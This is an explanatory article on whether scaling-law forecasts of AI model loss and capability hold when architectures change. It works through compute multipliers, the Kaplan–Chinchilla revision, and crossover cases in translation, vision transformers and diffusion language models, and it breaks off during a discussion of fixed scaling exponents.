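# Whether scaling-law forecasts hold when AI architectures change

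## What does a scaling-law forecast predict, and what is an architecture change?

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, measure each one's error, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a model that is too expensive to train more than once. Since 2020, developers have used these curves to decide how big a model to build, and forecasters have used them to estimate what AI systems will be able to do years from now. Each curve is fitted to models with the same architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections inside the network. But the architectures in use change over time. Most language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, until transformers, which relate all the words in a passage to one another directly, replaced them in the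 years after 2017. It is still unclear how well a forecast made before such a change holds afterward.

The error that a scaling law predicts is called the *loss*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over text kept out of training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent. A lower loss is better, but two losses are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

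*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. For a transformer it is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The same amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. A run is *compute-optimal* when its combination of model size and training tokens gives the lowest loss for the compute used.

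### The law and its parts

Along a series of compute-optimal runs, loss usually follows a curve that Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write as

L(C) = E + A(C/C₀)^(−γ)

where C is training compute and C₀ is a reference budget, chosen for convenience. E is the *loss floor*, the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The *coefficient* A is the height of the curve above the floor at the reference budget. The *exponent* γ sets how fast that remaining height shrinks as compute multiplies. With γ = 0.178, ten times the compute leaves 66 percent of the reducible loss (the part above the floor), and halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

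The formula derives from a two-variable one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) modelled loss as L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β, with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the added loss from a finite model, and the third is the added loss from finite training. If N is chosen to minimize total loss for a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, both terms shrink in proportion to C^−γ as the budget grows, where γ = αβ/(α+β).

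On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss L − E falls in a straight line with slope γ. The total loss L instead flattens as it nears E, so a loss curve that levels off may still match its scaling law's prediction exactly. The value of E also matters a good deal, and it is hard to estimate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) partially reconstructed Hoffmann's data and fitted the same formula again. They didn't train a different model, but the estimate of E rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats and the implied exponent from about 0.155 to 0.178.

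An exponent quoted without its floor can mislead even more. Kaplan's basic fit of loss against compute has no floor, and its exponent of 0.057 makes progress look about a third as fast as an exponent of 0.178 does. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced the difference to Kaplan's missing floor, small models and different way of counting parameters.

### Forecasts of loss, of abilities and of dates

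People use "scaling-law forecast" for three different predictions. The narrowest is a *loss forecast*, which predicts the loss of a larger run with the same architecture, training method and kind of data. OpenAI made one for GPT-4. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted a scaling law, including a minimum loss that more compute can't reduce, to models trained by the same methodology with up to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used this law to predict the run's final loss, and the prediction was highly accurate.

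That is close to the best case. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, gathered 485 published models and fitted more than a thousand laws to them. The best error they typically obtained was about 4 percent, slightly more than the 3.5 percent by which loss can vary when the same model is retrained from a different random start. They also tried taking the model-size terms of a law from another family of models. The error was under 1 percent when they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter ones, but 37 percent when they went from 8.7 billion parameters to 175 billion in the OPT family. Both families are transformers, so a borrowed law can fail even when the architecture doesn't change.

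An *ability forecast* goes further and uses the predicted loss to predict what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues left this step open, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in capability. The step has proved less reliable than predicting the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training after the main run, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, can also shift task scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. A forecaster who predicts the loss correctly can therefore still be wrong about whether the model writes working programs.

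A *dated forecast* is about the best model in the world at some future time, whatever its design. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the problem into how much compute there will be by a given date and what capability that compute will produce. It multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to get effective compute, which it conservatively estimates will grow about tenfold a year. Gains from new architectures are not counted separately but included in the gains from algorithms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that these algorithmic gains have historically been two- to sixfold a year, and notes that experts disagree about how long they can continue.

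Some forecasts that give dates use no scaling law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line to the capability scores of models that were the best at their release and extends it, and notes that this ignores what drives the trend. Accounting for a driver such as compute can change the forecast substantially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tied growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete to growth in compute, and applied OpenAI's compute projection. One milestone, completing month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability, came seven years later than the simple trend implied. Trend extrapolation assumes continuity, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes, and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

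A new architecture invalidates a loss forecast until someone fits a new curve. A forecast for a particular date may still hold if new designs have been arriving all along and the trend already includes their effect.

### The compute multiplier

A loss gap of 0.05 nats between two architectures means little by itself, so researchers convert it into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did this for improvements added after training by finding a smaller improved model that beats a larger unimproved one and comparing the compute used to train each. For architectures, the *compute multiplier* (or compute-equivalent gain) is the compute the old architecture needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new one needs. A multiplier of 1.25 means the old architecture needs 25 percent more compute.

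Whether this number is a constant depends on the two laws. Solve the scaling law for compute, and the budget needed to reach a loss ℓ is

C(ℓ) = C₀ · (A / (ℓ − E))^(1/γ)

If both architectures share E and γ, dividing the old architecture's budget by the new one's cancels the term ℓ − E and leaves (A_old/A_new)^(1/γ), which is the same at every scale. Small differences in A have a large effect on this multiplier. With γ = 0.178, an A_new 5 percent lower than A_old gives a multiplier of 1.33.

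If the exponents differ, the cancellation fails. Written in terms of the compute C that the old architecture spends, the multiplier becomes

(A_old/A_new)^(1/γ_new) · (C/C₀)^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

which grows with C whenever the new exponent is the larger one. Take an invented pair, with exponents of 0.178 and 0.190, and let the new design's reducible loss be 5 percent higher at the reference budget. There the multiplier is 0.77, and the new design looks like a mistake. At about 58 times that budget it reaches 1. This is the *crossover*, where the ranking reverses. At 10,000 times the reference budget it is 1.38.

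Measurements show both patterns. Chen and colleagues found that making a transformer deeper gave a multiplier that stayed at about 1.08. When they modified the transformer to keep its extra layers useful and added depth partway through training, the multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.55 at 10^20. How often a new architecture changes the exponent is disputed. Chen and colleagues assumed that all their designs had the same floor. That is reasonable on identical data if the floor is the entropy of the text. But an architecture that could not represent some pattern at any size would have a higher floor, and the multiplier would then vary with scale even if the exponents were the same.

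A multiplier also needs a named baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token. Their multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs on ever larger compute budgets, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Multipliers for separate changes also can't simply be multiplied together. The individual gains that Gundlach's team measured between an LSTM and a modern transformer multiply to 21.7, but the changes together delivered 7.9.

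### What counts as a change of architecture

Replacing LSTMs with transformers is a change of architecture, and so is replacing an ordinary transformer with a mixture of experts. Swapping the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), improving the training text, or using reinforcement learning to train a finished model to reason at length does not change the architecture. Published figures often combine these kinds of change. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" for architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and the split between model size and data, and a figure for "algorithmic progress" is usually at least that broad. Some changes affect both the architecture and the training method, such as adding layers to a network halfway through training.

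Even a change to a model's structure alone can require a different training recipe, because settings that suit one design may not suit another. When Chen and colleagues trained a modified transformer with the standard transformer's settings, its advantage in the scaling exponent disappeared. Researchers comparing architectures need to tune each one separately, or the results will partly reflect how well the training settings suit each design.

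A new architecture can also start out worse than an old one in two senses. It can have a higher loss at the same small compute budget, in which case the curves may cross later. Or its first public model can be worse than the best existing model at release. This can happen even if the design is better at every budget, because its developers spent less compute on the first attempt. Conversely, if a design loses at small scale, its first public model may still come from a run large enough to win, so the public never sees the earlier disadvantage. Only a comparison at equal compute is evidence about whether the curves cross.

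A *plateau* is a lasting end to improvement along a stated axis (compute, data or calendar time). Neither retuning nor further scaling removes it. A *temporary dip* is worse or stalled performance that ends with more scale, better tuning or a finished training run. The axis has to be stated because a model that has stopped improving with more parameters can still improve with more data.

### How the law changed while the architecture stayed the same

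The best-known revision of a scaling law involved no new architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on one fixed learning-rate schedule. They concluded that, as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training data only as C^0.27. Developers therefore built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers of up to 16 billion parameters, matching the schedule to the length of each run. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways: from the lowest points of all the training curves together, from groups of models trained with equal compute, and from the two-variable formula. All three methods gave exponents near 0.5 for both size and data. As a test, they trained Chinchilla,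 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann's team blamed the fixed learning-rate schedule for the earlier result. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation by reproducing Kaplan's law and then correcting it one step at a time. On one dataset, the exponent for model size began at 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before a correction for batch size. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the compute used by the network's last layer, then to 0.60 when they shortened the warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs), and then to 0.50 when they tuned the optimizer for each model size. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which Hoffmann's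 team had thought essential, made little difference.

Researchers still disagree about which of these errors mattered most. Pearce and Song mainly blame Kaplan's exclusion of embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Lourie and colleagues found that tuning matters enormously, while the way parameters are counted has little effect. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not see a law at all, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Lourie and colleagues judged a law by how well it predicted loss, whereas Pearce and Song were explaining the exponent for model size. All of these accounts attribute the errors to measurement or training practice.

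A bad training recipe can make an architecture look bad. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's had the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and by more at larger ones. A bad recipe can also make an architecture seem close to a plateau. Kaplan's formulas contradicted each other at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9×10^23 FLOPs, where the predicted loss fell below what a dataset growing that slowly could support. His team conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there, though they called the numbers highly uncertain. Chinchilla's training run used about 6×10^23 FLOPs, about two-thirds of that amount. But the contradiction depended on data growing with compute as C^0.27. If data grows as C^0.5 instead, the same formulas give two nearly parallel curves, with exponents of 0.048 and 0.050, that do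 not meet at any practical budget.

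## Do new architectures start worse and end better?

If new architectures usually lose at small scale and win at large scale, forecasters should discount a new design's early failures, and a law fitted to the old design will eventually be too pessimistic. Three comparisons fit this pattern best: neural against phrase-based machine translation, transformers against convolutional networks for images, and diffusion against ordinary language models on repeated text. Researchers measured a crossover in each, but later researchers built a stronger version of whichever side had lost, and much of the difference disappeared.

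### Machine translation

Phrase-based translation systems, the standard before neural ones, store pairs of short phrases found in translated text and combine them to make new translations. They aren't neural networks, so replacing them was a larger change than swapping one network design for another. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared phrase-based and neural systems on English–Spanish translation. They trained a system of each kind on 1/1024 of a corpus of 385.7 million English words and their Spanish translations, then repeatedly doubled the amount of data until they reached the whole corpus. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

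On the smallest sample, about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural output was fluent Spanish with no relation to the source. For example, a phrase about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election became one about a coordinating body for announcing self-determination. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words. It led by 25.7 to 24.7 on 24.1 million words, and by 31.1 to 28.4 on the full corpus. Giving the phrase-based system an extra language model, built from 2 billion words, narrowed the gap on the full corpus to 0.7 points.

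Östling and Tiedemann's *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages* (2017) likewise found that phrase-based translation worked best when data were scarce. But their modified neural system gave acceptable translations when trained on only 70,000 tokens, where the standard neural system failed completely. This was an early sign that the failure might not be inherent in neural translation.

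Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, put the blame on the settings. Koehn and Knowles had used settings typical of large corpora even on their smallest samples. Sennrich and Zhang ran a similar comparison on German–English transcripts of TED talks, from 3.2 million words down to 100,000. At 100,000 words the phrase-based system scored 15.9, and a neural system with settings close to the earlier ones scored 0.0. They then improved the neural system one step at a time:

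- A package of standard improvements, including a deeper network and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training, which discourages memorizing), brought it to 7.2.
- A smaller vocabulary, with 2,000 word pieces instead of 14,000, brought it to 12.1.
- Smaller batches of training text brought it to 12.4.
- Heavier dropout, including the random removal of whole words, brought it to 15.9.
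- Adjusting the learning rate, the depth and one other setting brought it to 16.6.

The tuned system beat the phrase-based one at every corpus size tested, so any remaining crossover lies below 100,000 words. On the same transcripts, the untuned system was still slightly behind the phrase-based one at 3.2 million words, scoring 25.7 against 26.6. Tuning therefore lowered the crossover by a factor of at least 32. The tuned system also did better on Korean–English, scoring 10.4 against 6.6 for the phrase-based system and 2.9 for the untuned one.

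Not all of this was tuning, since the first package changed the network as well as its settings. The distance from Koehn and Knowles's 15 million words is also uncertain, because the languages and the texts differ. (Sennrich and Zhang give the earlier crossover as more than 100 million words, but the scores in the original paper support 15 million.)

The neural system's learning curve was still steeper after retuning. As the training data grew from 100,000 to 3.2 million words, the tuned neural system gained 16.2 BLEU points and the phrase-based system gained 10.7. Neural translation ended better by a wide margin, but it started badly largely because of how people had trained it.

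### Image recognition

A convolutional network passes small filters across an image, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. It has to learn most of the spatial relations between patches from examples.

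Dosovitskiy's team compared the vision transformer with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. The transformers did worse after training on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images. To find out how much data would reverse this result, the team trained both kinds of model on 9, 30, 90 and all 303 million images in a Google collection called JFT. They used the same settings throughout and kept each model's best result before it began to overfit. A small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute on 9 million images but better on 90 million or more, so the crossover lay somewhere between those sizes. A larger pair behaved the same way.

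With the whole dataset available, however, vision transformers generally beat ResNets at equal compute across the range of budgets tested. They needed a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Only hybrids with convolutional early layers beat them at small budgets, and that lead disappeared in larger models. Published accuracy also did not drop when vision transformers were introduced. The largest one in the first paper scored 88.55 percent on ImageNet, against 87.54 percent for the best ResNet, and used about a quarter of the computing time.

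How much better the vision transformer ended up depends on which convolutional network it is compared with. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that researchers had examined separately over the previous decade into a convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) took NFNet, a convolutional design published at about the same time as the first vision transformers, and trained it on roughly 4 billion images without changing its architecture. Held-out loss fell in a straight line on logarithmic axes. The best model reached 90.3 percent on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4 percent with extra augmentation (altered copies of the training images) in the final stage. By their estimate, vision transformers had reached 90.2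 percent with 120,000 core-hours, 90.3 percent with 130,000 and 90.45 percent with 280,000.

Smith and colleagues argue that many earlier studies compared vision transformers with weak baselines, usually the original ResNet. They compared them with NFNet, a stronger convolutional network, but the comparison isn't controlled. The transformer scores come from other teams' papers and a slightly smaller image collection, and NFNet was optimized for TPU-v4 chips and does less well on others. Still, the transformers' compute multiplier was two to four over ResNets and roughly one over NFNet. Smith's team didn't repeat the experiments on small datasets, so the earlier finding that transformers overtake ResNets only with enough data still stands. On images, the new architecture therefore started worse with little data and ended about level with the best convolutional network tested.

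### Diffusion language models on repeated text

Ordinary language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A *masked diffusion* model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and it generates text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, used the same transformer for both and changed only the prediction task and which tokens the model can use. This changes the training objective more than the architecture, but it is the only one of the three cases with a formula for the crossover.

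They trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, with up to 800 passes over the same text. The axis is compute, with the amount of distinct text held fixed. On 100 million tokens, with a single pass and the model size that suits it, diffusion had a loss of 10.65 and the autoregressive model 7.07. With many passes the order reversed. The best autoregressive loss was 3.71, after 50 passes, and the best diffusion loss was 3.55, after 500. The compute at which diffusion catches up grows with the number of distinct tokens U as

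C_crit ≈ 192 · U^2.174

For 100 million tokens, the formula puts the crossover at about 5×10^19 FLOPs. Doubling the amount of text multiplies the compute needed to reach the crossover by 4.5. For the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, the crossover would be near 5×10^28 FLOPs, about 80,000 times what that model's training run used. Extrapolating that far beyond the fitted range gives only a rough guide, but it shows how strongly the result depends on text being scarce.

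The reversal happens because diffusion models gain more from repeated text. In these experiments, repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for about four passes with an autoregressive model and about 100 with a diffusion model. Diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the same text keeps giving the model new prediction tasks.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of crossover at larger scale in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens and varied how many of those tokens were distinct. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones during training when there were between 0.5 billion and about 1.5 billion distinct tokens, but not when there were more. Larger models crossed over earlier. In a separate test, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook a matched autoregressive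 model on coding benchmarks when both were trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times. Prabhudesai's formula predicts that a crossover with 10 billion distinct tokens would require about 10^24 FLOPs, roughly 70 times what the whole run used. The formula describes the best loss at each compute budget, and evidently doesn't carry over to benchmark scores at a single model size, which is what Ni's team compared.

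Both teams kept weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that limits memorizing, at its usual setting of 0.1, which turned out to matter a lot. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks. The plain autoregressive model scored 46.8 percent and the diffusion model 48.1. An autoregressive model with randomly masked inputs scored 48.0, which suggests that masking produces most of diffusion's advantage. But an autoregressive model with stronger weight decay scored 50.0, and one with light dropout in its feed-forward layers scored 51.3.

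Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar result for loss. When they trained models of 257 million parameters on 100 million distinct tokens with the usual weight decay, diffusion again had the lower loss, at 3.60 against 3.88 for the autoregressive model. Stronger weight decay improved both, to 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the autoregressive model. They regard these two losses as comparable because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss. They had also tuned the weight decay for the autoregressive model and used the same setting for diffusion. They conclude that weak regularization of the autoregressive models explains most of the earlier gap.

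Some disagreements remain. Ni's team tried dropout on autoregressive models at rates from 10 to 90 percent, but it didn't close the gap. Prabhudesai's team had no success with dropout in the attention layers, which is consistent with Gao's finding that only dropout in the feed-forward layers helped much. Autoregressive models can also benefit from techniques used in diffusion models. When Xu and colleagues added a second prediction task on masked text to a well-regularized autoregressive model with 1.4 billion parameters, its loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests which diffusion-style alterations of the text help autoregressive models.

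When fresh text is plentiful, diffusion language models still need more compute to match autoregressive ones. An earlier estimate put the gap at 16 times. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They replaced the usual upper bound on the diffusion model's loss with an exact value and got 12.8 times, a compute multiplier of about 0.08. Their best variant needed only 3.0 times the compute. It writes left to right in blocks of four tokens and would be autoregressive with blocks of one, so the gap narrowed partly because the design moved closer to autoregression.

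The fitted exponents were nearly equal, at 0.062 for autoregressive models and between 0.062 and 0.066 for the diffusion variants. If extended, the line for the full masked diffusion model would cross the autoregressive line at around 10^36 or 10^37 FLOPs. The largest runs used to fit those lines took 10^20 FLOPs, so the estimate shows only that no crossover is within reach. Other kinds of diffusion might do better. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports slightly better scaling for models that learn from randomly replaced tokens instead of hidden ones, and suggests that these could eventually outscale autoregressive training. It relies on models of up to 570 million parameters and on other researchers' autoregressive results. A survey, *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), still listed scaling on abundant data as an open question in July 2026, and Wang's later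 study covers only masked diffusion.

### Designs that start well and fall behind

The opposite pattern also occurs, and there are many examples in the broadest comparison of architectures. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They refer to ten architectures, but their results cover twelve designs, the standard transformer and eleven alternatives. They trained each design in up to five size classes, from "tiny" to "XL". The table gives each alternative's loss minus the standard transformer's loss in the same class, so a negative number means the alternative did better.

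| Design | Main difference from the standard transformer | Gap at its smallest size | Gap at its largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Mixture of experts | −0.46 | +0.13 |
| GLU | Gated feed-forward layers | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Several output distributions combined | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Evolved | Found by automated search; adds convolutions | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Dynamic convolution | Convolutions that vary with position | −0.01 | +0.21 |
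| Lightweight convolution | Simple convolutions | +0.03 | +0.26 |
| Funnel | Shortens the sequence as it goes up the layers | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| MLP-Mixer | Simple mixing layers when reading the input | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| Universal | Applies the same layers repeatedly | +0.26 | +0.06 |
| ALBERT | Shares parameters across all layers | +0.34 | +0.59 |
| Performer | Attention whose cost grows only linearly with text length | +0.41 | +0.55 |

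None of the six designs that started behind the standard transformer finished ahead of it. The Universal transformer came closest to starting worse and ending better, cutting its deficit from 0.26 to 0.06, but it had no XL version to test whether it would eventually take the lead. Five designs started ahead, and only the mixture of softmaxes was still ahead at the end, using about 1.8 times as much compute per pass. The largest Switch model's result deserves little weight because Tay's team think they scaled it badly.

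Performer fell further behind the standard transformer as it grew. Going from the base to the large size reduced Performer's loss by 2.7 percent and the standard transformer's by 8.4 percent. (Tay and colleagues call this an improvement in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, but the percentages fit the loss itself.) The large Performer had a higher loss than the small standard transformer, which uses about a ninth of the compute per pass. Tay's team also fitted a straight line to performance against compute for each design. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, compared with 0.32 for lightweight convolution and 0.25 for Performer.

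The experiment is seriously limited because every model trained for 2^19 (524,288) steps, whatever its size. The biggest models therefore saw no more text than the smallest, so the curves show the effect of model size at a fixed training length and aren't compute-optimal. A design that learns slowly but keeps improving would look worse here than in longer runs, as diffusion does after a single pass over its text. Models in the same size class also match only roughly in compute.

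All the designs used essentially the same training recipe, taken from an earlier transformer called T5. That recipe probably favoured the standard transformer, as shared settings did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Retuning might shrink some of the gaps in the table, particularly the small ones. Performer would need a very large improvement to close its gap, but the translation results are a reason not to rule that out.

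### The selection effect

Famous architectures, such as neural translation and the vision transformer, are a bad sample for estimating how often an architecture that starts worse later recovers, because recovering is part of what made them famous. Few people remember the designs that lost their first comparison and kept losing.

Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose researchers try 100 new designs. In small tests, 80 do worse than the current architecture, but 4 of those would overtake it at scale. The other 20 do better in small tests, and 6 of them keep their lead at scale. Four of the ten successful designs started worse, so a history of successful architectures would make slow starts look common. But a design that has just done worse in its small test has only a 5 percent chance of success, compared with 30 percent for one that has just done better. A forecaster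 judging a new design needs these success rates, but a history of successful architectures gives only the share of successes that started worse.

Published results are also biased in the other direction, because developers seldom pay for a large run of a design that did badly in a small one. Some real crossovers therefore probably go unseen, and published results cannot show how many.

The famous cases exaggerate how often slow starters recover because they include only eventual winners. Tay's sample avoids that problem but has its own selection effect. Researchers often present a new architecture with results at one size or a narrow range of sizes, and a design that beats the transformer there is more likely to attract attention. A design chosen for a good result at one scale will tend to look worse at others, partly because luck or favourable settings contributed to the first result. Published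 alternatives to the transformer therefore probably exaggerate how often good starters fade, and some of the fading in the table could occur even if architectures had no general tendency to fall behind.

### How general the pattern is

Even the three favourable cases differ. Neural translation and vision transformers needed more data than their rivals before they outperformed them. But diffusion has an advantage when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, and that advantage shrinks as the supply of text grows.

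The data version of this claim has a plausible explanation, at least for images. A design with fewer built-in assumptions must learn from examples what the older design already has built in, so it does badly on small datasets but is less constrained on large ones. It is reasonable to expect the same of future designs with fewer assumptions. But the size of the initial disadvantage depends heavily on tuning, as Sennrich and Zhang's factor of 32 shows, and the eventual advantage depends on how good the older design is.

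There is much less evidence for the pattern that matters most to scaling-law forecasts, in which a new architecture with plenty of fresh data loses at small compute budgets and wins at large ones. Vision transformers generally led ResNets across the budgets tested. Masked diffusion has trailed throughout. In Tay's experiment, no architecture that started behind finished ahead. Koehn and Knowles varied the amount of data, not compute, so their translation results can't show whether the pattern holds. The transformer's win over the LSTM could be another example, but only if the two have different scaling exponents.

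Such crossovers can happen wherever exponents differ, but these cases give no reason to expect one from any particular new design. If a new architecture does worse than its predecessor at small compute, that is evidence against it, provided both had ample data and were tuned separately. The result is little evidence of how the architecture will do at scale if the dataset was small or the new architecture was run with its predecessor's settings.

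## Does a new architecture change the slope of the scaling curve or only its height?

Suppose a forecaster has a good scaling law for the current architecture, and then a better architecture replaces it. If the new one changes only the coefficient, its compute multiplier is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, an architecture with a multiplier of 2 reaches any given loss about six months earlier than forecast. Comparing the two architectures at any one compute budget is enough to correct the forecast.

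A change in the exponent causes a larger forecast error. Suppose the exponent rises from 1/6 to 1/5, and the multiplier is again 2 at today's budget. For a loss that the old architecture would need 1,000 times today's compute to reach, the multiplier is 6.3, so the forecast is 16 months too late. The error keeps growing with scale, and a comparison at a single budget can't show that growth.

### The case for fixed exponents

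The idea that architecture affects only the height of the curve began as an observation. Gundlach and colleagues cite two papers as finding little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers: *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) and *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (neural machine translation; Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022). Chen and colleagues, who dispute the idea, call it the conventional wisdom.

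Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theoretical reason for it. They divide a language model's loss into a floor and three other parts:

L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

L₀ is the loss floor. τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. m is the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token, and ℓ is its number of layers. Each of the three terms comes from a different mechanism.

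A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Usually only a few tokens are plausible, so the model has to push their scores far above all the others. As the model gets closer to the right probabilities, the gradient (the signal that tells training how to adjust the parameters) shrinks as a power law. From this, Liu and Gore derive an exponent of 1/3 for the part of the loss that depends on training time, so halving that part takes eight times as much training. They argue that the details of the text hardly affect the exponent, because the slowdown comes from softmax and the loss function.

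A model has to represent many more features of language than it has dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, and the resulting error is inversely proportional to the model's width, or number of dimensions.

The layers of a trained transformer mostly make small, similar corrections to the same running representation, rather than building on one another in distinct stages. Their errors partly average out, and averaging independent errors over ℓ layers shrinks the squared error as 1/ℓ. In a toy network, the loss can also fall as 1/ℓ³ if the layers act as successive steps of one smooth calculation, but real models fit 1/ℓ better.

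The exponents for model size and compute follow from these three. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given number of parameters N, the sum of the width and depth terms is smallest at a fixed ratio m/ℓ. Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), so both terms shrink as N^(−1/3). If the model sees each token only once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens D, so the data term shrinks as D^(−1/3). With α = β = 1/3, the formula γ = αβ/(α+β) gives a compute exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, which is between the two estimates from Hoffmann's data, 0.155 and 0.178.

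Architecture and data still affect the coefficients, so a new design can have a compute multiplier above 1, but only a constant one.

Liu and Gore checked the law against three families of models. One family, Pythia, has eight public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and copies of each were saved throughout training. With the exponent set to 1/3, the training-time part of the loss fell along the same line for all eight. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary for four of the Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37. There is less evidence on width and depth, because they estimated both coefficients and the floor from only six models.

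The reconstructed Chinchilla data cover a wider range of shapes. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu (2026) fitted all three exponents freely to about 200 of those runs and got 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The first two agree with the predicted value of 1. The data exponent falls below the predicted 1/3 by about three times its stated uncertainty, perhaps because training time and the amount of text aren't exactly proportional. Another group's Farseer models keep width and depth in strict proportion, so they can't be used to separate the effects of the two, but their losses fit the predicted exponents for model size, data and compute.

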